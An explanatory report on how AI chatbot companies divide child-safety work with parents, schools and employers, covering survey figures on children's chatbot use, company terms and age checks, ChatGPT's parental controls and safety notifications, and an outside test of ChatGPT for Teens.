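# Parents, Schools and Employers as Overseers of AI Use alongside Company Safeguards

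## What does it mean for parents, schools and employers to oversee AI use?

Companies that make AI chatbots build protections into their products, but they also rely on parents, schools and employers to supervise how people use them. Researchers still know little about how much of the safety work falls to these overseers or whether they can do it. ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, was released only in late 2022, and research on supervising such tools has barely begun.

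In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 15-year-old American girl uses ChatGPT at home, at school and at her Saturday job in a garden centre. At home she uses it on her phone. Her parents want the phone out of her bedroom by ten, and her father has been meaning to look at the parental controls offered by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At school she uses it on her school laptop for history homework, under a policy that lets pupils gather ideas with it but not write paragraphs. At work her manager has her answer customer emails, and she pastes them into ChatGPT on her own phone. The staff handbook, which she has never opened, forbids this. Employers call the use of AI tools they have not approved "shadow AI".

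She uses one chatbot under three sets of rules. Suppose she starts asking it, late at night, how to get through a day on very little food. Her teachers don't see the conversation because it is on her phone, and her manager has no reason to look. Her parents know only that she has seemed tired.

### How many children use chatbots

Most children her age have used a chatbot. The American nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and found that 67% had used one. The share was 58% among 9- to 12-year-olds and 71% among 13- to 15-year-olds.

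In a separate survey weeks later, Common Sense Media (2026) questioned a nationally representative 1,211 children of the same ages for its general Census of young people's media habits. It ran from 29 April to 11 May, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026), and 65% of the children had used AI in their free time. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 49% of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion, a chatbot built to act as a friend or character. The share was 36% at age nine, 55% at eleven and 73% at thirteen, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). If the sample held equal numbers at each age, it included only about 135 nine-year-olds, so the 36% could be off by about eight points either way. The March survey's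 figure for under-13s was higher, at 58%, probably because it covered AI of every kind, including for homework, while the later survey covered free time. On either figure, the age limit keeps out only about half of the children it is meant to exclude.

The word "chatbot" is also too narrow for many household rules. In the March survey, 75% of children had used the AI summaries that appear above search results, more than had used a chatbot, and a ban on ChatGPT does not cover those summaries.

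### What companies build and what other people add

Company safeguards are protections an AI company builds into its model and product, such as training that makes the model decline certain requests, filters that check messages for dangerous content, and default settings for teenagers. Family and institutional oversight means the rules, settings and supervision that parents, schools and employers apply to other people's use of AI. The two differ in who has to act. Parental controls involve both, but it makes more sense to count them as family oversight because the company's software does nothing until a parent turns it on.

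Oversight of this kind takes several forms, which fail in different ways.

Technical settings are the most mechanical form of oversight. A parent can link a child's account to their own and change its settings, a school can filter websites, and an employer can block a service on the office network. These settings keep working when no adult is awake. But each covers only the device, network or account where it is set, so a school's filter doesn't cover a student's own phone. Common Sense Media points out that people can also use ChatGPT without signing up, which leaves a parent no account to link.

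Written rules can in principle reach further, because they can cover every device a person owns. Schools and employers usually put theirs in an acceptable-use policy, a document on what members may do with a technology. These rules work only on people who know them and choose to follow them. In the March survey, 73% of children said that a teacher or their school had told them what they should and should not use AI for in schoolwork. Only 56% said the school had discussed using AI safely, and 51% had heard how to judge whether its answers were accurate. The schools' rules seem to be mostly about cheating, which is a reasonable concern for a school, but they would do little for the girl and her meals.

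In direct supervision, an adult watches the screen, reads the chat history or walks round the classroom. This is the most adaptable form of oversight, since a person can notice things that no rule or filter covers. It also takes the most time, and a 15-year-old has a fair claim to some privacy.

Oversight also includes unwritten norms, meaning what a family, class or workplace treats as normal. People learn these mainly through conversation and example. In the March survey, 56% of children said a parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely. This was true of 59% of children who used AI and 36% of those who did not, so some families may have the conversation after the child has started using it. Norms also come from outside the home. Common Sense Media has advised parents to keep under-18s off companion-style chatbots altogether, the Colorado news station KRDO reported. Researchers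 use the term "parental mediation" for everything parents do to shape a child's media use, from settings to conversation.

### Several imperfect barriers

Oversight by parents, schools or employers is not reliable alone, and neither are the company's own safeguards. The usual argument for having them all is that they back one another up. Safety specialists often compare such defences to slices of Swiss cheese, an image proposed by the psychologist James Reason. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, placed between a hazard and the person it could hurt. A hazard that gets through one slice will usually be stopped by another, and harm follows only when the holes line up. NHS Wales, the Welsh health service, lists culture, education and training as examples of slices, so a family's habit of talking about what happened online would count as one.

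The image came with a view about blame. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, distinguished a person approach to accidents from a system approach. The person approach looks for forgetfulness or inattention in whoever was closest, such as a nurse or surgeon in a hospital. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes and looks at the defences around them. Both fit the girl's case. Her father was careless in never getting round to the parental controls. But a protection that stays off until a busy parent finds a settings page will be off in many homes, and scolding one father does not change that.

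*Hot cheese*, a paper proposing a replacement for the Swiss cheese model, grants that the model is vivid and memorable but reports the complaint that it is too simple and static. The complaint is partly justified here, because the safeguards can affect each other. A parent who trusts the company's filter may check their child's phone less often. A school that bans chatbots on its laptops may move the homework onto phones, where the school can see less.

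### The five steps

For a human layer to stop a harm, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone has switched the protection on.
2. Someone or something detects the danger.
3. A responsible adult hears about it.
4. The adult acts.
5. The action helps.

One failure anywhere is enough to break the chain. In probabilities, the chance that the layer works is the product of the chances at each step, with each one taken on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded:

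P(works) = P(on) × P(detected | on) × P(told | detected) × P(acts | told) × P(helps | acts)

If a layer of oversight depends on five steps that each succeed nine times in ten, it works 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which is worse than intuition suggests. If each step succeeds eight times in ten, the layer works about a third of the time.

The March survey provides a rough figure for one of these steps, telling an adult. In the survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen something from one that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Of that group, 33% had told a trusted adult the last time it happened, 53% had not, and 14% preferred not to say. The group is small, around 140 children, and what upset them may often have been mild. In these cases the child has to both notice the problem and report it. If telling succeeds a third of the time and each of the other steps succeeds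 nine times in ten, the whole chain works in about 22% of cases. Making one of the other steps fully reliable would raise that only to 24%, while doubling the rate of telling would double it.

When a child doesn't tell a parent about a problem, the most direct alternative is a safety notification, a message sent to a linked parent when the company's system classifies the child as being at serious risk. Suppose company safeguards miss 10 in every 100 dangerous conversations, and parental oversight catches 22% of those. If the two fail independently, about 8 in 100 get past both. But if the notification depends on the same software that missed the danger, no message goes out for those conversations, and parental oversight may add almost nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once. A false birth year can also cause one if both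 the teenage settings and the parental controls depend on it.

### On by default, or waiting for someone

The first step in the chain is uptake, the share of the intended people who have a protection turned on, and it depends heavily on who has to make the effort. An opt-in protection covers nobody until somebody turns it on, while a default covers everyone it is meant for unless somebody turns it off. Uptake limits what every later step can achieve. If every family faces the same risk, an opt-in control that prevents 90% of some harm where it is used, but is on in one family in ten, prevents 9% of the harm overall. A much cruder default that prevents 30% and stays on in nine families out of ten prevents 27%.

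The even-risk assumption overstates how much opt-in tools help, because parents who look for a control are likely to be those who were already paying attention. Parents must also know there is something to control before they can opt in, and many do not. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did.

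Companies have responded to public pressure over teenagers' use of chatbots both by restricting it themselves and by giving parents controls. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, stopped letting teenagers hold back-and-forth conversations with its characters after families sued, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their teenagers' suicides or mental health problems, KRDO reported. That restriction applies without any action by parents. Meta announced that it would let parents block their teenagers from chatting with AI characters on Instagram, which protects the teenagers whose parents use the block.

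A drawback of default settings for children is that the company must know which users are children. Methods of establishing a user's age, known as age assurance, include asking for a birth date, checking documents, and age prediction, in which a model estimates from how someone uses an account whether they are under 18. Moving from opt-in to default therefore replaces uncertainty about whether parents will turn the settings on with uncertainty about whether the company's system will get users' ages right. The company can at least work on the second problem for all its users at once. The number of nine-year-olds on chatbots suggests that asking for a birth date does not solve the problem.

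### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether any of this reduces harm is a question about cause, and studies differ a good deal in how well they can answer it.

A correlational survey measures whether two things go together at one point in time. In the March survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that lonely children may turn to AI for support, or that leaning on AI may crowd out healthier ways of coping. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. A larger study by the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, has the same limitation. It covered 5,560 students at 21 American schools and found that those who used AI for friendship or companionship were more likely to report a past suicide attempt, but as EconoTimes noted, the design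 cannot show which came first. Surveys of parental controls can mislead in either direction. Controls look harmful when parents install them because a child is already in trouble, and look better than they are when parents also provide regular meals, early bedtimes and a lot of conversation.

A randomised trial can avoid this problem. A researcher might take a thousand families, help a random half to set up controls, and compare the two halves six months later. Random assignment should spread anxious and relaxed parents about equally between the halves. A fair comparison includes every family in the first half, even those who switched the controls off after a week, because controls don't work if families abandon them. Trials also have limits, since the families are volunteers, the follow-up is usually short, and a thousand families are far too few to detect a change in something as rare as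 suicide.

A natural experiment lies between the two. Researchers compare people whom a law or product change treats differently. If a country barred under-16s from social media, researchers could follow 15-year-olds and 16-year-olds before and after the ban took effect. Such a study can cover millions of people and a rule as it is actually enforced, but it assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the ban.

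Hardly any of the stronger kinds of research exist yet for AI. Common Sense Media calls its March survey an inaugural study, meant as a baseline. The research record on television, phones and social media is much longer, and the same people oversee their use, often through settings on the same devices. AI also appears to be spreading at least as fast as social media did. About 73% of American teenagers who were online used social networks by 2009, which Common Sense Media counts as roughly three years after Facebook's launch.

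The comparison is weaker in places. Most children who use AI use it for schoolwork (85% in the March survey), so switching it off takes away help with schoolwork in a way that switching off a video app does not. Only 11% of teenage users in the later Census said they enjoyed AI "a lot", so limits designed for entertainment that children struggle to put down may not suit it well. The older record should be most useful for predicting what adults will do, including whether parents turn a control on, whether staff read a policy, and whether anyone follows up on a warning. It is a poorer guide to detection, because a screen-time timer counts minutes, while a chatbot company's software can process every word of a conversation and could in principle pick up the girl's questions about food on the first night.

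## Which safety tasks do AI companies leave to parents, schools and employers?

AI companies' contracts and usage rules are the clearest record of who is responsible for which safety tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic set different minimum ages, 13 for ChatGPT and 18 for a Claude account, but otherwise divide the work in much the same way. Users have to check the answers, and businesses that build on the models have to protect the children who use their products. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which requests to refuse and which accounts to close, but hardly anyone has the job of responding when a child is in trouble.

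An AI company can leave a safety task to others in three ways. It can include the duty in its terms, which people usually accept by clicking a button. It can build a control and leave a parent or administrator to switch it on. Or no document may assign the task to anyone, so it falls to whoever happens to notice. Even terms may not ensure that someone does the task, because many people accept them without reading them, and parents often haven't accepted any.

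### Age and permission

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to be at least 13, or older where a country sets a higher minimum, and anyone under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. Its *Europe Terms of Use* also require users under 18 to ask their parent to read the terms with them.

The child makes this promise. The parent signs nothing, and the terms include no step at which OpenAI checks with the parent. The gap Pew Research Center found between teenagers' and parents' accounts of chatbot use suggests how often permission is missing. If both groups answered accurately, something like a fifth or more of the teenagers who use chatbots have parents who don't know about it and so can hardly have given permission. The clause makes clear who is at fault when a child uses ChatGPT without asking, but it does little to make parents supervise.

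In its own product, OpenAI does most of the age checking that the clause in its terms appears to leave to families. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users into a teenage version of the chatbot if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The defaults in OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* include limits on harmful topics and encouragement to seek support from real people. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can verify their age to remove the restrictions, according to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. So the 15-year-old with the garden-centre job should get the teenage version even if her father never opens the settings page, as long as she gave her real age or the software guesses correctly.

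OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and it argues that access must come with protections designed for teenagers. The argument is reasonable, but it commits OpenAI to distinguishing 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, which is much harder than refusing access to both.

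Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to be at least 18. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being younger and deactivate their accounts, and in April 2026 that it would ask some users for government ID and a live selfie, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. In some American states, new laws require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with app developers such as Anthropic. Anthropic can't correct a wrong age from an app store, so users locked out by mistake have to contact the store's support team, according to Anthropic's help page *Minimum age requirement access restriction*.

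Parents therefore have to register a child's phone under the child's real age, a job that no chatbot company mentions in its terms. Where an app store relies on the age in the phone's account, the block would then apply without the parent doing anything else. A hand-me-down phone still signed in under the father's name would presumably be treated as an adult's.

### Children who use the model inside another company's app

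Anthropic's age limit covers its own accounts. Other businesses can pay to build Claude into their software through an API, and some of them serve children. A 15-year-old who can't open a Claude account can still talk to Claude inside a study app, where the business that built the app is mainly responsible for protecting her.

Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes developers responsible for safeguarding their own products against child sexual exploitation, and refers those with young users to further guidelines. These suggest age verification, content filtering, systems for monitoring and reporting problems, and teaching materials for children. Anthropic's reason is that developers know best how their own users behave. Developers must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and comply with child-privacy law, such as the American Children's Online Privacy Protection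 Act. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation starts, but it warns that such measures can fail and that developers need their own as well.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires products serving minors to comply with the guidelines, but enforcement is looser than the rule. Developers choose which technical measures suit their product, and Anthropic checks compliance through periodic audits. If a business has a high rate of violations and has not put the measures in place, Anthropic may ask it to add them, and may suspend it if it ignores the request or the violations continue. A study app could in principle launch to thousands of children with no age check and hear from Anthropic only after enough violations had occurred. The approach is understandable, since auditing every small developer before launch would be expensive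 and would keep out some harmless products, but it means that children use careless apps before the problems are found.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. The May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers prohibits them from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent, which makes the business responsible for a check that OpenAI's own terms leave to the child. OpenAI has also published ready-made safety policies that developers can use to protect teenagers, covering topics such as harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), OpenAI offers these as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and they do not include all of its internal safeguards. A developer who relies on them alone will have less protection in place than OpenAI uses itself.

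If the girl asks her questions about food in ChatGPT, she gets the teenage defaults, and her father could have linked his account to hers. If she asks them in a homework app built on the same model, the model's training still applies, but ChatGPT's age prediction and parental controls do not. Whether anyone looks for a pupil in distress then depends on the app's developers.

### Schools and employers as account holders

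Organisations that pay for AI get much more control than families do. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), administrators of the business and education versions of ChatGPT can add, suspend and remove users. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for larger organisations, may also be able to read, share and delete what their staff write and see records of how staff use the service. The organisation must first obtain any consent it needs from its staff.

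Administrators do not have to use these powers. The service terms do not require them to open the logs, so a firm can buy the version of ChatGPT that is easiest to supervise without supervising anyone's use of it. OpenAI still holds a business customer responsible for all activity on its account, including activity by outsiders who use the model through an app the business has built.

Both companies also let an organisation take control of an account that someone opened with one of its email addresses. Once the user has been notified, OpenAI can move the account into the employer's workspace, where an administrator can restrict or remove access and read its contents, which may include personal conversations. Anthropic has a similar clause.

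None of this helps the garden centre. The girl uses ChatGPT on her own phone and, presumably, through her own email address, so her account has no administrator. She promised OpenAI that she had the rights and permissions needed for whatever she typed in, which she almost certainly lacks for her employer's customer emails. OpenAI may use what people type into individual accounts to train its models unless they opt out, but it does not train on business customers' content unless they agree. An employer that bans ChatGPT and provides no alternative may therefore expose its data more than one that pays for business accounts, if enough of its staff ignore the ban.

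Business customers may not put protected health information into OpenAI's services without signing a separate agreement, and even then only some of the services are suitable. When staff connect ChatGPT to another company's application, OpenAI disclaims responsibility for the data once it has passed to that company. The employer has to decide which connections to allow, and a small firm may have nobody to do this.

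OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) assign several duties to schools. A teacher can open an account by confirming that they are at least 18 and that the school has authorised them to accept the terms on its behalf. The school is then responsible for securing access to accounts, for any notices and permissions that student data requires, and for making sure teachers follow its own policy. If the teacher never asked the school for authorisation, it has duties on paper that its head doesn't know about. The school's administrators may later take over the account and see classroom content, but they don't have to.

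Anthropic is more restrictive with schools. Its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which cover American primary and secondary education, let a school give access only to its own employees. The school must warn them not to rely on factual claims without checking them, and it must have the legal authority to share any student records it enters. Pupils are not users under these terms, so the school has no pupil conversations to supervise until it buys a learning app that runs on an AI company's model.

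The companies also limit how schools and employers can use AI to supervise pupils and staff. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using its services to infer people's emotions in workplaces or schools, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic prohibits tracking people's communications without their consent. A school that wanted to use OpenAI's services to read pupils' messages and score their moods would have to rely on the safety exception, which might cover a pupil at risk but would be hard to justify for a whole year group. These limits protect privacy but also rule out some of the cheaper ways for a school to spot a child in trouble.

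### Checking the answers

Checking answers is the task that AI companies hand over most widely, to adults and children and on free and paid accounts. OpenAI requires users to evaluate answers for accuracy before using or sharing them, and Anthropic tells users not to rely on answers without independent confirmation. A 13-year-old with a free ChatGPT account has in effect agreed to check its answers, which is hard for someone who is using it because they don't know the answer. In practice a teacher or parent does the checking, if anyone does, and the child's terms don't mention their role.

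The rules are stricter when an AI's answer affects someone other than the user. OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as education and employment without human review. Anthropic defines review in more detail. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the answer, must examine it before anyone acts on it, must have the authority to change it, and remains responsible for the result. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

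Anthropic's list of high-risk uses includes ordinary ones, such as setting workers' shifts and deciding that a pupil has cheated. If the girl's manager let Claude decide who works on Saturdays, the manager would have to review the rota properly and tell the staff how it was made. A teacher who asks Claude whether a pupil wrote an essay and acts on the reply has the same obligations. Probably few managers or teachers know this.

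OpenAI's rules for teachers are harder to follow. OpenAI lists assessing learning as a proper use of a teacher's account, but the same terms prohibit using any output about a person for a purpose that could materially affect them, such as educational decisions. Feedback on a practice essay is presumably allowed, but a mark that counts towards a pupil's final grade may not be, and OpenAI leaves teachers to work out which uses are allowed.

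Users are responsible for more checking when the software can do more. OpenAI makes users responsible for overseeing its agentic features, which can send messages and make purchases for them. They have to give clear instructions, set limits and review what the software does, with more care when more is at stake. People use agents to avoid doing a job step by step, so a user who reviews everything loses much of the benefit. Most people will probably review less than the terms require, and even less after the agent has worked well for a few weeks.

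### What companies keep, and what nobody has

The companies themselves decide how to handle the most dangerous requests. Among other things, Anthropic prohibits help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and sexual content involving children, and it runs safeguards that block some outputs as the model produces them. Customers with a legitimate reason, such as security researchers, can apply for adjusted safeguards in certain areas, but Anthropic decides whether to grant them. OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case. Parents and employers cannot waive these rules for their children or employees.

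AI companies also keep the power to punish. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts, and OpenAI can also remove access. With business accounts, OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend the user, then act itself if the customer is slow. Both companies prohibit academic cheating but depend on schools to define it. One school may let pupils use ChatGPT to gather ideas but not to write paragraphs, while another allows both, and OpenAI has no obvious way of knowing which rule applies to a given essay.

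Other companies draw the line in different places, as Character.AI's own limit on teenagers' chats and Meta's optional block for parents show.

Responding to a child in crisis is the clearest example of a task that companies leave to others without saying so. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic reports it to the relevant authorities, including when a child may be at imminent risk. Neither company's usage rules commit it to similar reports when a child is at risk of suicide or starvation. Safety notifications fill part of the gap, but they reach only parents who have linked an account, so they belong with the optional tools.

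The usage rules are poorly suited to a child in distress. Anthropic prohibits asking for methods of restricting food, and OpenAI prohibits using its services to facilitate disordered eating, so the girl asking how to get through a day on very little food would be breaking Anthropic's rules and perhaps OpenAI's. The usual penalty is loss of access, which would end that conversation without telling anyone who could help her. OpenAI's teenage defaults are kinder, since they encourage young users to seek support from real people, but they leave it to her to do so.

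The table shows who is responsible for each task. A party has a task by default if it is responsible for the task without anyone having to switch anything on. A party that has a task by default under a contract may not carry it out.

| Task | Who has it by default | Who does it only if they choose to | How it leaves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | The AI company in its own app; the developer in other apps | Parents, by registering a child's phone under the right age | Contract |
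| Content limits | The AI company in its own app; the company and the developer in other apps | Parents, through settings; schools and employers, through filters | Contract and optional tool |
| Time limits | Nobody | Parents, schools and employers | Optional tool |
| Watching for distress | The AI company's software, in part | Parents who link an account; teachers and managers who pay attention | Optional tool and silence |
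| Responding to a crisis | Nobody, apart from company reports of child sexual abuse | Any adult who finds out | Silence |
| Data protection | The AI company for its own systems; schools and employers for permissions | Individual users, by opting out of training | Contract and optional tool |
| Checking accuracy | Whoever uses the answer | Parents and teachers who look over a child's work | Contract |
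| Disciplining misuse | The AI company, through account limits and bans | Schools, employers and parents, under their own rules | Contract for business accounts, otherwise silence |

The table shows which tasks AI companies delegate, but not what share of the total safety work those tasks make up, so counting its rows would be misleading. No public figure divides that work between companies and everyone else. A company sets its content limits in software that covers every account at once, whereas people check accuracy individually, in a vast number of small acts, and many skip it. The salaries and computing power a company uses have no common unit with part of a parent's evening. Even if OpenAI published all its safety spending, nobody has measured the hours that parents, teachers and managers put in.

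## How do parental controls on AI chatbots work, and what have tests found?

ChatGPT's parental controls are the main way OpenAI can tell a parent that a child is in trouble, but they work only after the parent and the teenager both agree to them. OpenAI launched the controls in September 2025 and extended them in summer 2026.

### Linking the accounts

To link accounts, a parent sends an invitation from the ChatGPT settings page to the teenager's phone number or email address, and the teenager accepts it from their own account. A teenager can also invite a parent, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. One parent can link with several teenagers, but each teenager can link with only one parent at a time. If the parents have separated, the linked parent gets the notifications and has to pass them on to the other.

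ChatGPT lets a teenager refuse to link accounts with a parent, although a parent who pays for the phone has other kinds of leverage. There is a decent case for allowing refusal, since some teenagers are at risk from the parent who would be notified, and a 15-year-old will talk more easily about a control she agreed to than one she discovers. The drawback is that teenagers with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

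*OpenAI adds to parental controls* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that lawyers for affected families objected to the original controls because they work only if a parent already knows the child uses ChatGPT. OpenAI could not tell Hemmadi what share of the accounts it treats as belonging to minors are linked to a parent's, so the number of families that have linked accounts is not publicly known.

### What a parent can change, and what stays private

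Once the accounts are linked, the parent can set quiet hours, during which the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. The parent can turn off voice conversations, image generation and saved memories, and can stop OpenAI from using the teenager's chats to train its models. The parent can also control settings for ChatGPT's agent tools, such as whether code they run can connect to the internet. The teenager can see these choices but can't change them while the accounts are linked.

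Nearly all the features start switched on, including the use of chats for training, but quiet hours start switched off. OpenAI already reduces sensitive content for teenagers whose parents never link an account, so a parent who links one and leaves the settings alone changes very little about what the teenager sees. The parent does gain notifications, which are on by default. A linked parent may also be able to loosen the teenager's protections by turning off the sensitive-content safeguard.

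If the father of the girl with the garden-centre job set quiet hours from ten at night, she could no longer use that account for late conversations about food, but she could still ask the same questions at four in the afternoon. He could also turn off Health, a feature that connects ChatGPT to a teenager's health data, but that would not block general questions about health. No setting lets him stop ChatGPT from discussing a particular subject.

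OpenAI doesn't let parents who link their accounts to a teenager's see conversations, chat history or live activity, and its support staff won't hand over a transcript even after a safety notification. This privacy has some value in itself, and it is probably also practical, since a teenager who knew that her parents read everything could move to another chatbot within minutes. But parents can't judge for themselves whether a notification was warranted, or whether the absence of one means that all is well.

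### How a safety notification reaches a parent

OpenAI described the route in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025):

1. Software flags a conversation that may show a teenager thinking about self-harm.
2. A small team of specially trained people reviews it.
3. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out.

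OpenAI expected some false alarms and preferred them to staying silent. Human review should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch conversations the software failed to flag, because reviewers never see them.

The message briefly describes the type of concern and, where available, points to sources of support. OpenAI advises the parent to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment and help them reach someone they trust or a professional. In 2025 the company was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

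OpenAI has since widened the list of concerns it reports to parents. Reviewers can now notify them of behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating in ordinary chats, but not in ChatGPT's agent and coding modes. In July 2026 OpenAI added a notice for parents when it closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts. According to an update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of its launch post, this notice does not cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, or general anger. OpenAI had been under pressure over how it responds to signs of violence. The teenager who carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had held disturbing conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not inform the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report. In February the company promised to revise its rules on when to alert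 the authorities, Hemmadi reported.

Parents receive notice of a permanent ban only after OpenAI already considers the problem serious. OpenAI is gradually adding earlier notices for cases where ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive safety notifications. A teenager can therefore end the oversight even during a crisis. The unlinking notice may still be useful, since it is one of the few messages from OpenAI that doesn't depend on software recognising distress.

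The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI then notifies the parent, turns off teenage protections such as content limits and quiet hours, and stops the safety notifications. If the age is wrong, the parent can only ask the teenager to prove it, which the teenager may not want to do, because OpenAI does not let parents verify a child's age on their behalf.

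### ChatGPT for Teens and age prediction

Most of what OpenAI added in August 2026 works without a parent. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT for Teens consists of extra settings, model instructions, detection software and interface changes within the ordinary ChatGPT product.

Much of OpenAI's 18 August announcement concerns homework. In Study mode, ChatGPT gives hints and asks questions instead of giving the answer, and a new reminder suggests this mode when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut. A parent or teenager can also set Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode. OpenAI also announced reminders to take breaks and stricter limits on how the chatbot talks to teenagers. It is not meant to engage in romantic talk with them, foster emotional dependence on itself or present itself as having feelings. The announcement included the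 eating-disorder notifications, but the Institute found that they only went live on 10 September.

OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026 to find teenagers who have not given their real age. The prediction is based on the age the user stated, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses the account. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the safer teenage version, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Predictions can change, so an account may move into the teenage version months after its owner signed up as an adult.

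An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company that deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Adults wrongly given a teenager's limits have a reason to complain and a way to correct the error, while a 14-year-old whom the software takes for an adult will probably say nothing. OpenAI is therefore likely to hear about far more misjudged adults than misjudged teenagers, so complaints are a poor guide to how many teenagers the system misses.

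### How Meta, Google and Character.AI divide the work

Meta gives parents regular summaries, while OpenAI sends them occasional alerts. Since April 2026, parents who use Meta's supervision tools have been able to see the topics their teenager raised with Meta AI in the past week on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. The feature began in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and it shows themes rather than transcripts, according to Mediaweek's *Meta gives parents AI conversation insights for Teen Accounts*. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the categories include School, Entertainment, Lifestyle, and Health and Wellbeing, which can include mental health.

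The list has a maximum of ten topics and may be empty if the teenager's messages were too short to classify, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. It tells parents that their child is using the chatbot and can start a conversation, but it is a weak warning system. The Lifestyle category includes food, so a girl's questions about eating very little could appear under the same heading as fashion and holidays. Her parents would have to set up supervision, open the list that week and wonder about the entry. The number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision more than doubled in a year, according to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (2026), but without the starting number, we can't tell how many are enrolled.

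Google's Family Link, a tool for managing children's accounts, lets parents turn access to the Gemini chatbot on or off, according to *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists Apple's Screen Time, which can block the ChatGPT extension on Apple devices, and Microsoft Family Safety, which can block Copilot. Blocking a chatbot doesn't rely on software to recognise a dangerous conversation, but it also blocks homework help, and the switch offers no protection once access is on. The paper gives 13 as Family Link's minimum age for Gemini, although the Youth AI Safety Institute has also assessed a version for under-13s. The institute rated both that version and the one for teenagers High Risk, and Meta AI an Unacceptable Risk.

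In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a new age-assurance system, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The change meant that parents no longer decided whether to allow these chats. Teenagers can still create videos and stories with the characters, and parents can see reports of their activity and time spent, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one of the replacements, Stories, as a way to keep teenagers using the site.

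A company that withdraws open-ended chat from minors no longer has to spot crises in those chats, at least for the users it correctly identifies as minors. But a teenager who wants a companion may find another one with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's rule that Claude users must be at least 18 has the same advantage and drawback, but it covers a whole product rather than one feature.

### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

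The most detailed outside test of these controls comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media (2026) launched in May to test AI products that children use. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT accounts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest after the launch of the teenage version, between 25 August and 28 September. Most accounts gave ages from 13 to 17. The Institute rated ChatGPT an Unacceptable Risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent testing showed that the safety features worked.

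The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it is funded by philanthropy and industry, including the makers of some products it evaluates. OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Money from the company under test would normally be a reason to suspect leniency, but there is little sign of it here. Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's media, so it has some interest in finding problems. The Institute showed OpenAI a draft for factual review but gave it no say over the findings.

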